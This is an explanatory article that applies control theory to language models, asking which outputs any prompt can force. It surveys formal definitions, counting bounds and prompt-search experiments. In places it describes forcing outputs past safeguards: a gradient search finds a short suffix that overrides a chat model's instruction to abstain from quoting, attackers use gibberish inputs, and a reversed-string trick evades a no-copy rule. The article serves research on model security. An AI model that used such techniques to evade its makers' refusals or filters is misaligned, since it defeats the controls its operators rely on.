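# Reachability and controllability of language model outputs: what a prompt can and cannot make a model say

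## Treating a prompt as the input to a controlled system

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and continues it. People who build products on language models spend a lot of time rewording prompts to get the continuation they want. Research on reachability addresses the more basic question of which continuations any prompt can produce, given a particular model and a starting text already in its input. An output is reachable if at least one permitted prompt produces it. A model is controllable with respect to a list of outputs if every output on the list is reachable from every starting text. Both terms come from control theory, the mathematics engineers use to work out what a motor can and cannot make a machine do.

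In May 2023, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues published *Taming AI Bots*, which gives what they believe is the first formal definition of controllability for language models. It came after reports that users had talked a public chatbot into sentences that ordinary readers found spooky or outrageous. In October, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues published *What's the Magic Word?*, with a broader definition, a theorem about one component of the model, and experiments on three open models.

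Whether any prompt can make a model produce a given output matters for several practical problems. Someone who writes the standing instructions for a customer-service chatbot controls those instructions but, as the blog post *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs* points out, not what customers type or what a software tool sends back. They want to know whether any instruction of practical length will produce the behaviour they want. An attacker looking for a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to produce text its makers trained it to refuse, faces the same question. Researchers who steer a model by altering its internal numbers want to know how far that can change its behaviour. Anyone who says a model cannot output a working recipe for a nerve agent is making a claim about every possible prompt, including those nobody has tried.

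### How a model produces text

Before a model can process text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Bhargava and colleagues give the vocabulary size as about 30,000 tokens for the Llama family of models and 65,536 for the Falcon family. From a sequence of tokens the model computes a next-token distribution: one probability for each token in the vocabulary, all of them adding up to one. After "The cart rolled down the", a model might assign 0.6 to "hill", 0.2 to "slope", and a sliver to everything else, "Tuesday" included. (These numbers are invented.)

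A separate decoding rule picks a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Random decoding draws a token in proportion to the probabilities, usually after they have been adjusted by a setting called temperature. A high temperature flattens the distribution, which makes "Tuesday" more likely. A low temperature sharpens it, and as the temperature approaches zero, random decoding becomes greedy decoding.

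The program then appends the chosen token to the text, feeds the lengthened text back into the model, and gets a distribution for the next token. It repeats this loop until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The text so far is called the context. The network itself keeps no memory between steps, as Soatto and colleagues stress. A prompt can therefore influence the hundredth token only by still being in the context or by having shaped the ninety-nine tokens before it.

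### Embeddings, attention and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and later arguments refer to three of their parts.

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, often thousands of them, that represents the token inside the model. Embeddings lie in a continuous space, but only a limited set of points in that space correspond to tokens. The point halfway between the embeddings of "hill" and "slope", for example, usually does not. Some proofs let the controller choose any vector up to a certain length, which gives it more power than a person typing a prompt. If that controller cannot reach a target, a person typing a prompt cannot either, but the person may also be unable to reach targets that the controller can.

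Attention is the step in which positions in the text exchange information. For each position, an attention layer assigns positive weights to the positions it can draw on, then outputs a weighted average of transformed vectors from those positions. A prompt can influence the representation of other text only through this step, and because the weights add up to one, more weight on the prompt means less on the rest of the context, and vice versa. Bhargava and colleagues therefore chose attention as the place to prove a limit on control.

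The residual stream is the vector that the model keeps at each position. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into the next-token distribution. Because the layers work by addition, someone with access to the model's internals can also add a vector, which is one form of steering. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) treats a vector added to the model's internal state at each step as the control input, in place of a prompt.

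### A cart on a track

*Mathematical Control Theory* (Sontag, 1998), a standard textbook, describes controlling an object as influencing "its behavior so as to achieve a desired goal". One of its examples is a cart that a motor pushes along a straight line.

The state of the cart is its position and velocity. The state must include everything about the present needed to predict the future, and position alone is not enough because a cart at the three-metre mark could be rolling either way. The control input is the force from the motor. The transition map is the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input; for the cart, it comes from Newton's laws. The readout is whatever an observer measures, perhaps just the position. The reachable set from a given start contains every state that some permitted sequence of forces can produce. The cart is controllable if the reachable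 set from every start is the whole state space.

A reachable set means little unless we specify which inputs are permitted and for how long. With a weak motor and one second to act, the cart can reach only a small range of positions and velocities. Sontag proves that in a linear continuous-time model with no limit on the force, any state reachable from rest can be reached in an arbitrarily short time, but he notes that this can never happen in a physical system. For a language model, the usual limit is the number of tokens in the prompt.

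Sontag also puts an inverted pendulum on top of the cart. The state then has four numbers (position, velocity, angle and angular velocity), but there is still only one force. The linearized model, which is good for small angles, is still controllable. A linear system $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$ with $n$ state variables is controllable exactly when the matrix $[B, AB, A^2B, \dots, A^{n-1}B]$ has rank $n$. Sontag warns that controllability is far harder to characterize for nonlinear systems. Language models are nonlinear, and nobody has a rank test for them.

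### The same vocabulary for a language model

| Control theory | Cart | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position and velocity | The context: every token so far |
| Control input | Motor force | Tokens the controller may choose |
| Starting state | Where the cart is and how fast it moves | The imposed state: text the controller cannot change |
| Transition map | Newton's laws | Append one token |
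| Readout | Position sensor | The last few tokens, or a score computed from the text |
| Reachable set | States some permitted force brings about | Outputs some permitted prompt brings about |

Bhargava and colleagues make this exact. Time runs in steps, one token per step. At each step the controller either supplies a token $u(t)$ or passes, written $u(t) = \varnothing$. With $x(t)$ for the context and $+$ for appending, the transition map is

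$$x(t+1) = \begin{cases} x(t) + u(t) & \text{if } u(t) \neq \varnothing \\ x(t) + x' & \text{if } u(t) = \varnothing \end{cases}$$

where the model draws $x'$ from its next-token distribution given $x(t)$. The readout returns the last $r$ tokens.

In a simple example, the imposed state is "The cart rolled down the" and the target is "Tuesday". The controller writes up to ten tokens, the imposed text follows, the controller adds nothing more, and the model emits one token. If some choice of up to ten control tokens makes the model emit "Tuesday", the target is reachable from this state. Across a dataset of imposed texts and targets, the share of pairs in which the target is unreachable gives k-epsilon controllability, the measure Bhargava and colleagues use in their experiments.

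The control tokens come before the imposed text in this setup, but the opposite order is just as legitimate. Which text counts as imposed depends on who is trying to control the output. For the company that runs a chatbot, the customer's message is imposed and the standing instructions are the control input. For a customer trying to break the chatbot, these roles are reversed.

The readout can also be coarser than a string of tokens. In *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), one time step is a whole turn of conversation, and the readout is a measurement of the reply, such as its length or formality. A request for "a formal answer" then sets a target range on the formality scale, and many different texts fall within it.

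Random decoding complicates the definition of "reachable". At a high enough temperature, any sequence of tokens can follow any other, so every output is reachable, though almost all have a probability too small to matter. Soatto and colleagues therefore count a sentence as reachable only if the model produces it with probability close to one. Bhargava and colleagues assume greedy decoding, which gives each prompt a single output, so a sequence is either reachable or not. Their reachable set applies only to greedy decoding, and a chatbot that samples at random can occasionally produce outputs outside it.

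The two groups also disagree about which texts to analyze. Soatto and colleagues consider only "meaningful" sentences, roughly those that someone could assemble from pieces of text on the Internet, and argue that a well-trained chatbot is controllable within this space. Their conclusion depends on a postulate about how well-trained models map sentences to sentences, which they argue for but don't test experimentally. Bhargava and colleagues allow any token sequence and object that the restriction excludes unusual inputs and outputs by definition. Their objection seems right for questions about attackers, who don't have to write sensible prose.

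### Where the analogy strains

Three features of this system would look odd in a control textbook.

A language model's states are discrete. Pushing a cart slightly harder moves it slightly further, but there is no slightly different token, and swapping one token for another can change the output completely. Methods that work by small adjustments are therefore unreliable here. Discreteness also affects measurements. Cheng and colleagues note that even a formality score on a continuous scale from 0 to 1 can take only countably many values, because there are only countably many prompts. Estimators that return continuous regions would then report sets far too large to be useful. A cap on prompt length makes the number of prompts finite, so in principle one could try them all, but even short prompts are too numerous in practice. With Falcon's vocabulary, there are about $10^{48}$ prompts of exactly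 ten tokens. Testing a billion of them every second would take $10^{39}$ seconds, and the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old.

The state also grows, because appended tokens are never removed. A cart can return to its starting position, but the model can move from a given context only to longer contexts that contain it. The model therefore trivially fails the standard of controllability applied to the cart, so researchers study outputs instead of states. Soatto and colleagues describe the same loop but define the state as a fixed-length window that drops its oldest token as each new one arrives, so a long enough exchange pushes out the original prompt entirely. The two descriptions agree for short prompts well inside the window.

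Another difference is that each new token in a context comes from either the controller or the model, whereas the motor and friction act on the cart at the same time. The controller could therefore type the target output itself and declare it reached. Bhargava and colleagues rule this out by requiring the model to generate the tokens that the readout returns.

### Inner and outer estimates

Nobody can test $10^{48}$ prompts, so the exact reachable set of a real model is unknown, and the methods in this field approximate it from inside or outside. An inner estimate is the collection of outputs that someone has already found a prompt to produce. Every output in it is certain to be reachable, but it may leave out others that are reachable too. An outer estimate comes from proving a theorem about the model which guarantees that all reachable outputs lie within some larger set, which may also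 include outputs that no prompt can produce.

A prompt can be treated as the input to a controlled system, whose reachable set is every output that some permitted prompt can produce. An inner estimate of this set contains only reachable outputs, while an outer estimate contains all of them and possibly some unreachable ones. If a forbidden output is in the inner estimate, the model can produce it. If it is outside the outer estimate, no permitted prompt can produce it. If it is in the outer estimate but not the inner one, it may or may not be reachable. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) notes that exact reachable sets can be computed only in rare special cases, and that control engineers use outer estimates to prove a system safe and inner estimates to prove it unsafe. It also warns of false alarms, in which a loose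 outer estimate includes a forbidden output that the system cannot reach.

Prompt search, in which an algorithm changes a prompt token by token until the model emits the target, can show that a particular output is reachable. A failed search doesn't show that the output is unreachable, because a better algorithm might have found a prompt. Bhargava and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds the set of reachable outputs, but only for a single attention layer. Cheng and colleagues sample prompts at random and make a statistical statement about how much of the reachable set they are likely to have missed. That statement covers only outputs that random prompts produce reasonably often, so sampling can miss a forbidden output that one prompt in a trillion produces.

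## Stating the controllability question precisely

Whether a prompt can make a model say "Tuesday" after "The cart rolled down the" depends on who may write which tokens, where those tokens go, how many are allowed, which part of the text counts as the output, and how the model picks tokens. Researchers have set these conditions differently, so the same target can be reachable in one setup and unreachable in another.

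### What the controller may change, and when

In most of the work, the controller chooses tokens, but there are other ways to steer a model. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) covers prompt optimization alongside editing the model's parameters and intervening on its activations. The framework of Cheng and colleagues accepts any of these as the control input. We can infer little about the reachable set for one kind of input from the reachable set for another. *BOReFT* (Agarwal, Angell and colleagues, 2026), for instance, steers a model with a short list of numbers that shifts its internal vector once, at one layer and one position of the prompt. It learns a bounded box of such lists from example outputs. An output outside those examples may be unreachable from the box even if an ordinary prompt would produce it.

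It also matters whether the controller sees the imposed text before writing the prompt. The usual definitions assume so, which means that every imposed text may get its own prompt. A company writing standing instructions for a chatbot is in a worse position, because it must choose one instruction before any customer has typed anything. In symbols, with $x_0$ for the imposed text and $u$ for the prompt, the usual definitions ask for the statement on the left, and the company needs the one on the right:

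$$\forall x_0\ \exists u \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \exists u\ \forall x_0$$

If two customer messages need different instructions, the left statement can be true while the right one is false. Published controllability scores therefore overstate how well the company can control the model. They suit an attacker who can adapt each attempt to the existing text.

### Where the prompt goes and how long it may be

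In the models considered here, the internal vectors at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones. Control tokens placed before the imposed text can therefore change the vectors of everything that follows. Control tokens placed after it cannot change the imposed text's vectors, but they can strongly influence the output because the model computes its next-token distribution at the last control token. For example, a controller who may write after "The cart rolled down the" can add "hill the day after Monday, on a", which makes "Tuesday" a natural next word. A controller who may only write before it must find text that makes "Tuesday" follow "down the" directly.

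Bhargava and colleagues test only prompts that come first, because that is the layout for system prompts and for completing a partial text.

The length limit $k$ is a maximum, so raising it can add outputs to the reachable set but never remove them. Token limits are hard to compare across models. The Llama and Falcon families split text into tokens using different vocabularies, so ten tokens may hold more text for one than for the other, and Bhargava and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two families' scores directly. A limit can also be on time, and Soatto and colleagues give the example of a prompt engineer's working day.

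### What counts as the output

In their experiments, Bhargava and colleagues read a single output token. This makes measurement easy, but it can mislead. If the target is "Sure", a model that writes "Sure, I understand why you ask, but I can't help" has reached it even though it refuses. They also read the output immediately after the imposed text, whereas a model that first writes out intermediate reasoning gives its answer much later. Their definition covers that case if the output is read later, but their experiments don't.

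The rule that the model, not the controller, must write the target still allows prompts that contain the target. "Repeat after me: Tuesday" counts because the model generates the final "Tuesday". This is fine for testing whether a model follows instructions. But if the concern is that a model could reveal a dangerous recipe, a prompt that already contains the recipe doesn't test this, so such prompts should also be forbidden.

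### Greedy and random decoding

Under greedy decoding, an output is reachable if some permitted prompt produces it. Under random decoding, an output counts as reachable if some permitted prompt gives it a probability of at least a chosen threshold $\theta$.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that if no prompt can make a model produce a sequence under greedy decoding, then no prompt can give that sequence a probability above 50% under random decoding. A sequence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if it exceeds one half, every token's probability does too. Each token is then the most probable one at its step, so greedy decoding would have picked it.

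Greedy decoding can produce a sequence that is unlikely under sampling. Suppose a sequence has twenty tokens, each with probability 0.6 given the tokens before it. Greedy decoding produces it every time, but sampling produces it with probability $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.00004. A greedy reachable set therefore contains many long texts that a sampling chatbot would almost never write word for word, as well as everything that a prompt can make more likely than not.

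The decoding rule also affects how easy it is to search for a control input. Agarwal and colleagues note that as the control input varies, the score of a greedy output stays flat and then jumps, while the average score under random decoding changes continuously.

### Bhargava and colleagues' definitions

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the vocabulary and $\mathcal{V}^*$ the set of all finite token sequences. An output $y$ of $r$ tokens is reachable from the imposed state $x_0$ if there are a time $T$ and an input $u$ of some length $k$, with $k + |x_0| \le T$, for which the readout at time $T$ is $y$. The reachable set $\mathcal{R}_y(x_0)$ contains every such output. In the case they study, $T = k + |x_0| + r$, so the model writes $y$ straight after the imposed text. If $G_r(s)$ stands for the $r$ tokens that the model writes greedily after a text $s$, the reachable set with at most $k$ control tokens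 is simply

$$\mathcal{R}_y^k(x_0) = \{\, G_r(u + x_0) : |u| \le k \,\}.$$

A model is output controllable if

$$\mathcal{R}_y(x_0) = \mathcal{V}^* \quad \text{for every } x_0 \in \mathcal{V}^*.$$

A model is controllable if, for every starting text and every token sequence, some prompt makes the model produce that sequence. A model is not controllable if even one sequence is unreachable from one starting text. If prompt length is capped, no model is controllable, because there are finitely many prompts and infinitely many sequences.

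Cheng and colleagues ask for less. They call a system controllable on a chosen set of outputs $\mathcal{Y}'$ if every value in that set is reachable from every start. (Their formula requires the reachable set to equal $\mathcal{Y}'$, which would disqualify a model that can do more. Their explanation in words requires only that it include $\mathcal{Y}'$.)

Bhargava and colleagues make a different concession and replace "every" with a rate. Given a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs, each with an imposed state and a target, a model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable if

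$$\Pr_{(x_0,\,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, y \notin \mathcal{R}_y^k(x_0) \,\right] \le \epsilon.$$

For a starting text and target drawn at random from the dataset, the chance that no prompt of $k$ or fewer tokens produces the target is at most $\epsilon$. A small $\epsilon$ means the controller usually succeeds, but this is an average over the dataset, so a model with $\epsilon = 0.05$ might still have some starting texts from which hardly any targets are reachable. A large $\epsilon$ doesn't make a model safe from attack, since an attacker may need only one target.

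### A worked example with 20 pairs

Suppose someone draws 20 pairs at random and runs a prompt search on each. The search solves 12 pairs with at most two tokens, 17 with at most four, and 19 with at most ten. The measured $\epsilon$ is the share of pairs left unsolved at each limit, which is 0.40, 0.15, and 0.05 respectively.

| Most tokens allowed ($k$) | Pairs solved | Measured $\epsilon$ | 95% interval for the search's failure rate |
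|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.19 to 0.64 |
| 4 | 17 of 20 | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.38 |
| 10 | 19 of 20 | 0.05 | 0.001 to 0.25 |

The last column gives exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals, which are wide because 20 pairs is a small sample. One failure in 20 is compatible with a search that fails on a quarter of the pairs in the wider collection.

These intervals describe how often the search fails, and $\epsilon$ concerns how often no prompt exists. Every solved pair is reachable, but some unsolved pairs may be reachable too. The number of unreachable pairs is therefore at most the number of unsolved ones:

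$$\epsilon_{\text{true}} \le \epsilon_{\text{measured}}.$$

Suppose two of the three pairs left over at $k = 4$ do have a four-token prompt that the search missed. The measured value for these 20 pairs is then 0.15, while the true value is 0.05. Misses can only raise the measured value, so the upper ends of the intervals are still valid upper limits on $\epsilon$ for the wider collection. The lower ends are not valid lower limits, and the true value could be zero in all three rows.

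Trying every token in the vocabulary can remove this uncertainty for one-token prompts. Bhargava and colleagues report that this takes one to four minutes on one graphics processor for a model with 7 billion parameters. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so trying every two-token prompt the same way would take between six weeks and six months for a single pair.

### How the dataset sets the score

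The choice of targets can matter more than anything else in the definition, so a value of $\epsilon$ means very little without the dataset it was measured on. Bhargava and colleagues tested Falcon-7b on three kinds of target with the same limit of ten tokens. They measured an $\epsilon$ of about 0.03 when the target was the actual next word in a Wikipedia passage, 0.11 when it was one of the 75 tokens the model already rated most probable, and 0.54 when they drew it uniformly from the vocabulary. The first figure is low partly because a model trained to predict text often produces the right next word without help.

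How far the interval can be trusted also depends on how the pairs were sampled. The uniform test used 616 pairs, which gives a margin of about four percentage points either way if the pairs are independent. The test with the 75 most probable tokens used 1,875 pairs, but these came from only 25 passages with 75 targets each, so a single passage that is unusually hard to steer away from affects 75 results. The test on the larger Falcon-40b used only ten passages. A standard interval that treats pairs from the same passage as independent would probably be too narrow.

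### Meanings instead of strings

Soatto and colleagues start from the complaint that nobody wants to steer a chatbot to an exact string. People care about what it says, and many strings say the same thing. They therefore define a meaning as a set of sentences. Take a function $\phi$ that turns a complete sentence into a list of scores, one per class, and assign the sentence to the class with the highest score. Two sentences are equivalent, written $x' \overset{\phi}{\sim} x$, if they land in the same class. The meaning of $x$ is its equivalence class:

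$$[x] = \{\, x' : x' \overset{\phi}{\sim} x \,\}.$$

The controllability question depends on $\phi$, which comes from human judgements. If annotators sort sentences into "toxic" and "tame", there are two meanings, and sentences with no words in common can have the same one. If the annotators disagree, the meanings are unreliable. Soatto and colleagues measured how evenly votes split between pairs of answers in four collections of online questions. The average entropy was between 0.77 and 0.85 bits. An even split gives 1 bit, and a 75–25 split gives 0.81.

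Next they restrict which sentences count. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the sentence segments found on the Internet, and $\sigma(\mathcal{I})$ everything one can build from them by cutting, joining and completing. A set of sentences is meaningful if it lies inside $\sigma(\mathcal{I})$. False and illogical sentences qualify. Single tokens don't count as segments, since otherwise every string would be meaningful, but the definition sets no other minimum length. If the segments are very short, a lot of nonsense still counts as meaningful.

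Reachability comes with a probability threshold:

$$\mathcal{R}_\theta = \{\, x \in \mathcal{R} : P(x) \ge \theta \,\},$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ contains every sentence the model could generate at all. They call a model well-trained if $\mathcal{R}_\theta \subseteq \sigma(\mathcal{I})$ for some $\theta > 0$, so that every sentence above the threshold is meaningful. This is weaker than their description of a model that generates all meaningful sentences with high probability. A model that emits tokens uniformly at random satisfies the formula, because at $\theta = 0.5$ its set is empty.

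A model is controllable, in their sense, if for every meaningful sentence there is a starting token from which the model produces that sentence with probability close to one in a limited number of steps. They then extend the control input from one token to a partial sentence, and later to turns in a conversation. Requiring probability close to one is stricter than greedy reachability, because each token in the sentence must then have probability above one half, which makes it the greedy choice. The requirement is also much harder to meet for an exact sentence than for a meaning, since a chatbot might refuse a request 99% of the time and almost never use the same words twice. The formal definition is stated for sentences, although the explanation around it describes reaching any sentence with the right meaning.

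### Two theorems and a postulate

Soatto and colleagues simplify a conversation so that each turn is one token. The context is a window of $C$ tokens. In every round, the two oldest tokens drop out, the model adds a token $f(x)$, and the user adds a token $u$. They ask whether the user can bring the last $\ell$ tokens of the window to any desired values from any starting context. When $\ell$ is even, the user types half of those tokens, which Bhargava and colleagues' rule against typing the target would not allow.

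Their proof uses $C = 6$ and $\ell = 4$, where one round does this:

$$(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, x_5, x_6) \;\to\; (x_3, x_4, x_5, x_6, f(x), u).$$

Suppose the window should end in $a, b, c, d$. The user types $d$. The tokens $a$ and $b$ must already sit in the last two places before the round begins, and the model must supply $c$. So for every choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$, some older text $x_1, \dots, x_4$ must satisfy $f(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, a, b) = c$. This is the necessary condition. With the most recent $\ell - 2$ tokens held fixed, the next-token map must be surjective, which means that some choice of the older tokens makes any given token come next. (Proofs of surjectivity for real architectures are a separate matter, for later.)

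The sufficient condition concerns a single position, which is the fourth when $C = 6$ and $\ell = 4$. With the other five tokens fixed, each choice of the fourth token determines the model's next token. If this map is a bijection for every choice of the other five, so that each token in the vocabulary is produced exactly once, the theorem implies that the last four tokens are controllable.

As stated, this theorem fails on a small example. Suppose the vocabulary is just 0 and 1, and the model outputs 1 when an odd number of $x_4, x_5, x_6$ are 1. Changing $x_4$ always changes the output, so the map is a bijection. But starting from six zeros, the model only ever repeats the user's previous token, so $x_4$ and $x_5$ stay equal and no input leads to a window where they differ. The gap in the proof is that a token the user types affects the model twice, once from the sixth position and again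 after it has moved to the fourth, and the two effects can cancel.

The condition is also implausible for real models if we read it as a claim about tokens. A model that continues both "The old cart rolled down the" and "The old cart raced down the" with "hill" violates it. Soatto and colleagues also let the state consist of continuous score vectors. In that case the example is weaker evidence against the condition, because the two sets of scores could differ slightly.

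Soatto and colleagues add a postulate to get from these theorems to the claim that chatbots are controllable. They assume that a well-trained model's map from contexts to contexts is surjective, both on arbitrary sentences and on meaningful ones, and that on meanings it is effectively a bijection. They use "effectively" to mean that one can invert the map with high probability through prompt engineering. This comes close to assuming what they want to show. The postulate also concerns whole contexts, so it doesn't supply the one-position bijection that the second theorem needs. They call it "the most fragile element of our analysis" and say that testing it would take experiments beyond what was feasible in 2023.

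### Whether to count gibberish

Bhargava and colleagues object to the restriction to meaningful sentences. They cite Soatto and colleagues' admission that a model fed gibberish operates outside its training distribution, where the theory cannot predict the reachable set. Cheng and colleagues likewise say that earlier theory, including this work, often depends on impractical assumptions.

There is a reasonable case for the restriction. Almost every token sequence is gibberish. A vocabulary of $10^4$ tokens and a context of $10^3$ allow $10^{4000}$ sequences, while Soatto and colleagues estimate that the Internet contains roughly $10^{10}$ tokens of text. (They put the number of sequences at $10^{30000}$, apparently because they swapped the base and exponent.) A definition that treats all sequences alike mostly measures whether a model can produce noise, which few people need to know. Training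 also gives some grounds for assumptions about how a model handles ordinary text, but hardly any for assumptions about how it handles random strings.

These arguments work better for outputs than for inputs. Most applications lose little by ignoring gibberish outputs, but ignoring gibberish inputs leaves out attackers who use them to get readable answers. Restricting the inputs is justified if something enforces the restriction, such as a filter that rejects nonsense before it reaches the model. Soatto and colleagues recommend safeguards on both input and output, partly because arbitrary inputs could in theory let an adversary extract the model's weights. With a filter, the permitted prompts are those it lets through, including any nonsense it fails to recognize.

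## Counting how much text a prompt of a given length can force

A cap on prompt length limits what any model can output, whatever its size or training. Suppose the imposed text is fixed and decoding is greedy, so that each prompt gives exactly one output. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the number of prompts of at most $k$ tokens is

$$1 + V + V^2 + \dots + V^k \approx V^k,$$

because nearly all of them have the full length. These prompts can produce at most that many different outputs. There are $V^r$ strings of $r$ tokens, so the share of them that is reachable is at most about $V^{k-r}$.

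With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, prompts of up to ten tokens can reach at most about one in 50,000 of the possible eleven-token outputs. For twelve-token outputs, the limit is about one in 2.5 billion, and each additional output token divides it by 50,000 again. For outputs no longer than the maximum prompt length, the bound doesn't rule out any strings.

The bound overestimates how many outputs are reachable because it assumes that every prompt gives a different output, while in practice many prompts lead to the same few common continuations. It proves that most eleven-token strings are out of reach of a ten-token prompt but doesn't identify which ones, so it can't show that a particular forbidden sentence is unreachable.

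Cheng and colleagues prove a closely related lemma that a deterministic model can reach at most $\min(|\Sigma|^\tau, |\mathcal{U}|^\tau)$ outputs after generating $\tau$ tokens, where $\Sigma$ is the vocabulary and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of inputs available at each step. Their controller may intervene before every token. If it has to write one prompt in advance, the second term becomes the number of prompts, which gives roughly $\min(V^r, V^k)$. The limit also applies to a readout such as length or formality, because each text has only one score, so there can't be more distinct scores than texts.

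Random decoding loosens the bound only a little. The probabilities of all $r$-token strings after a given prompt add up to one, so at most $1/\theta$ strings can have probability $\theta$ or more. Prompts of up to $k$ tokens can therefore give at most about $V^k/\theta$ strings a probability that high. With $\theta = 0.01$, the maximum reachable share of eleven-token outputs rises from one in 50,000 to one in 500, but for twelve-token outputs it is only one in 25 million. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. If prompts may be no longer than a fixed fraction of the answer's length, then for every sufficiently long answer length there is some answer that no permitted prompt makes likely. With realistic vocabularies, this holds for any fraction up to very nearly one.

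### The price of an arbitrary string

There is also a simple way to get almost any string out of a model, which is to write "Repeat after me:" and then the string. If the instruction takes $c$ tokens and the model obeys, a prompt of $r + c$ tokens reaches any string of $r$ tokens. Write $K(y)$ for the length of the shortest prompt that elicits $y$. Combining this copying bound with the counting bound gives

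$$r \;\le\; K(y) \;\le\; r + c$$

for all but about one in $V$ of the strings of length $r$. An arbitrary string of 100 tokens therefore costs at least 100 tokens and perhaps 105. The same counting argument shows that no compression program can shorten most files.

The left side is a theorem, but the right side depends on the model. A small model with no training in following instructions may copy badly, and a chatbot may refuse. The right side also fails if the rules forbid prompts that contain the target. Such a rule has to cover disguised copies too, because an attacker could otherwise write the target backwards and ask the model to reverse it, in a prompt of about the same length.

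A prompt generally has to be longer if it must force several texts, as a company's standing instructions do. Suppose the company wants a chosen $r$-token reply to each of $N$ customer messages. There are $V^{Nr}$ possible sets of replies, so forcing an arbitrary set takes a prompt of about $Nr$ tokens. Yu and colleagues show that, for replies up to a fixed length, one can build a transformer for a given set of messages that needs a prompt close to this length. But they prove that if replies may be of any length, there are sets of messages for which no transformer can be prompted to give every set of replies, even when the prompt length may grow as a power of the reply length. As the prompt gets longer, the difference between two messages has less effect on the model, and its outputs for them become similar.

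### Strings that cost less than their length

Some strings can be forced with much shorter prompts than most strings of the same length. "Count from 1 to 1000" is only a few tokens long, but a chat model that follows it writes thousands. The counting bound allows prompts this short to work for only a tiny minority of long strings, and the model's training and the imposed text determine which ones. For example, if a long contract is already in the context, "repeat the contract" reaches all of it.

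Yu and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why the long texts a short prompt can force are ones the model already favours. If an answer is long enough and the prompt much shorter, the model gives the answer almost the same average log-probability per token with the prompt as without it. A short prompt can change the opening a great deal, but later tokens depend mostly on the text generated so far. Once the model has written "1, 2, 3, 4", the next number is likely with or without the original instruction. In a long string of random tokens, the earlier tokens don't make the next one likely. The theorem doesn't specify how long the answer must be for a given model, so the result may be weak at the lengths people use.

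### Measuring the price of real text

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned this idea into a test for memorized training data. Their adversarial compression ratio is the length of a text divided by the length of its shortest eliciting prompt:

$$\text{ACR}(y) = \frac{|y|}{K(y)}.$$

Under this definition, a training text counts as memorized if the ratio is above one. Finding a prompt that elicits the text is not enough to show memorization, because a model that is good at repeating will output anything it is asked to repeat.

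The search for $K(y)$ starts with a prompt of five random tokens and uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. If it finds a prompt that makes the model produce the text exactly, it tries again with one token fewer. If it fails, it adds five tokens and allows more steps. The experiments used models from the Pythia family, whose training data is public.

| Text given to Pythia models | Result |
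|---|---|
| 100 strings of 3 to 17 random tokens | None compressed |
| Associated Press sentences published after training | None compressed |
| Famous quotations (Pythia-1.4B) | Average ratio 1.17; 47% compressed |
| Paraphrases of those quotations (Pythia-1.4B) | Average ratio 0.68; 11% compressed |

The result for random strings was close to certain in advance. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the expected number of compressible strings among 100 random ones is at most 0.002 for any model. This result is a useful check on the experiment but provides no information about Pythia. The news sentences are more informative because ordinary English is far more predictable than random tokens, so the counting argument doesn't rule out short prompts that elicit it. Either such prompts don't exist for these models or the search missed them. The drop from quotations to paraphrases suggests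 that short prompts can elicit quotations because their exact wording appeared many times in the training data.

At the average ratio of 1.17, a prompt is still only slightly shorter than the text it produces. Schwarzschild and colleagues also compared these ratios with those of an ordinary program for compressing short English texts, and far fewer texts had ratios above the program's.

The ratio was higher on a chat model, Llama-2-7B-chat, partly because it counted only the tokens added by the search and not the words "Give me a famous quote", which were already in the prompt. Two added tokens were enough to produce a particular 16-word quotation. When the researchers inserted an instruction to abstain from famous quotes, the model refused, but a new search found another short addition that made it produce the quotation again. The average ratio over five quotations was above 4.7 with and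 without the instruction.

Since the search can miss shorter prompts, these ratios are lower limits on the true ones. Replacing the gradient-based search with random swaps gave slightly worse prompts but the same pattern across types of text. There may be no fast search that always finds the shortest prompt. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a prompt of limited length makes a transformer produce a given answer under greedy decoding is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. This means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. But their main proof encodes logic puzzles in specially built transformers, so it doesn't show how hard the search is on models trained on ordinary text.

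### Why a vector carries more than a token

All these prices assume that the controller types tokens. A controller who can write directly into the model's embedding space pays far less.

Choosing one token from the 128,256 in Llama 3's vocabulary supplies about 17 bits of information. If the controller supplies a vector instead of a token, it can set every number in the vector freely. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) calculate that a vector of 2,048 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 32,768 bits, enough to specify about 1,931 arbitrary tokens. This is the counting bound again, with $2^{32768}$ possible inputs in place of $V$. The limit depends on finite precision, because infinitely precise numbers would allow infinitely many inputs and counting would give no limit.

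To see how much of this capacity a model can use, Kuratov and colleagues froze the model, placed one trainable vector in front of a text, and adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model predicted the text. They trained a separate vector for each text. The texts were passages from public-domain books, passages from fan fiction published after the models were trained, and random sequences of dictionary words. With one vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from the books or fan fiction and up to 792 tokens of random words.

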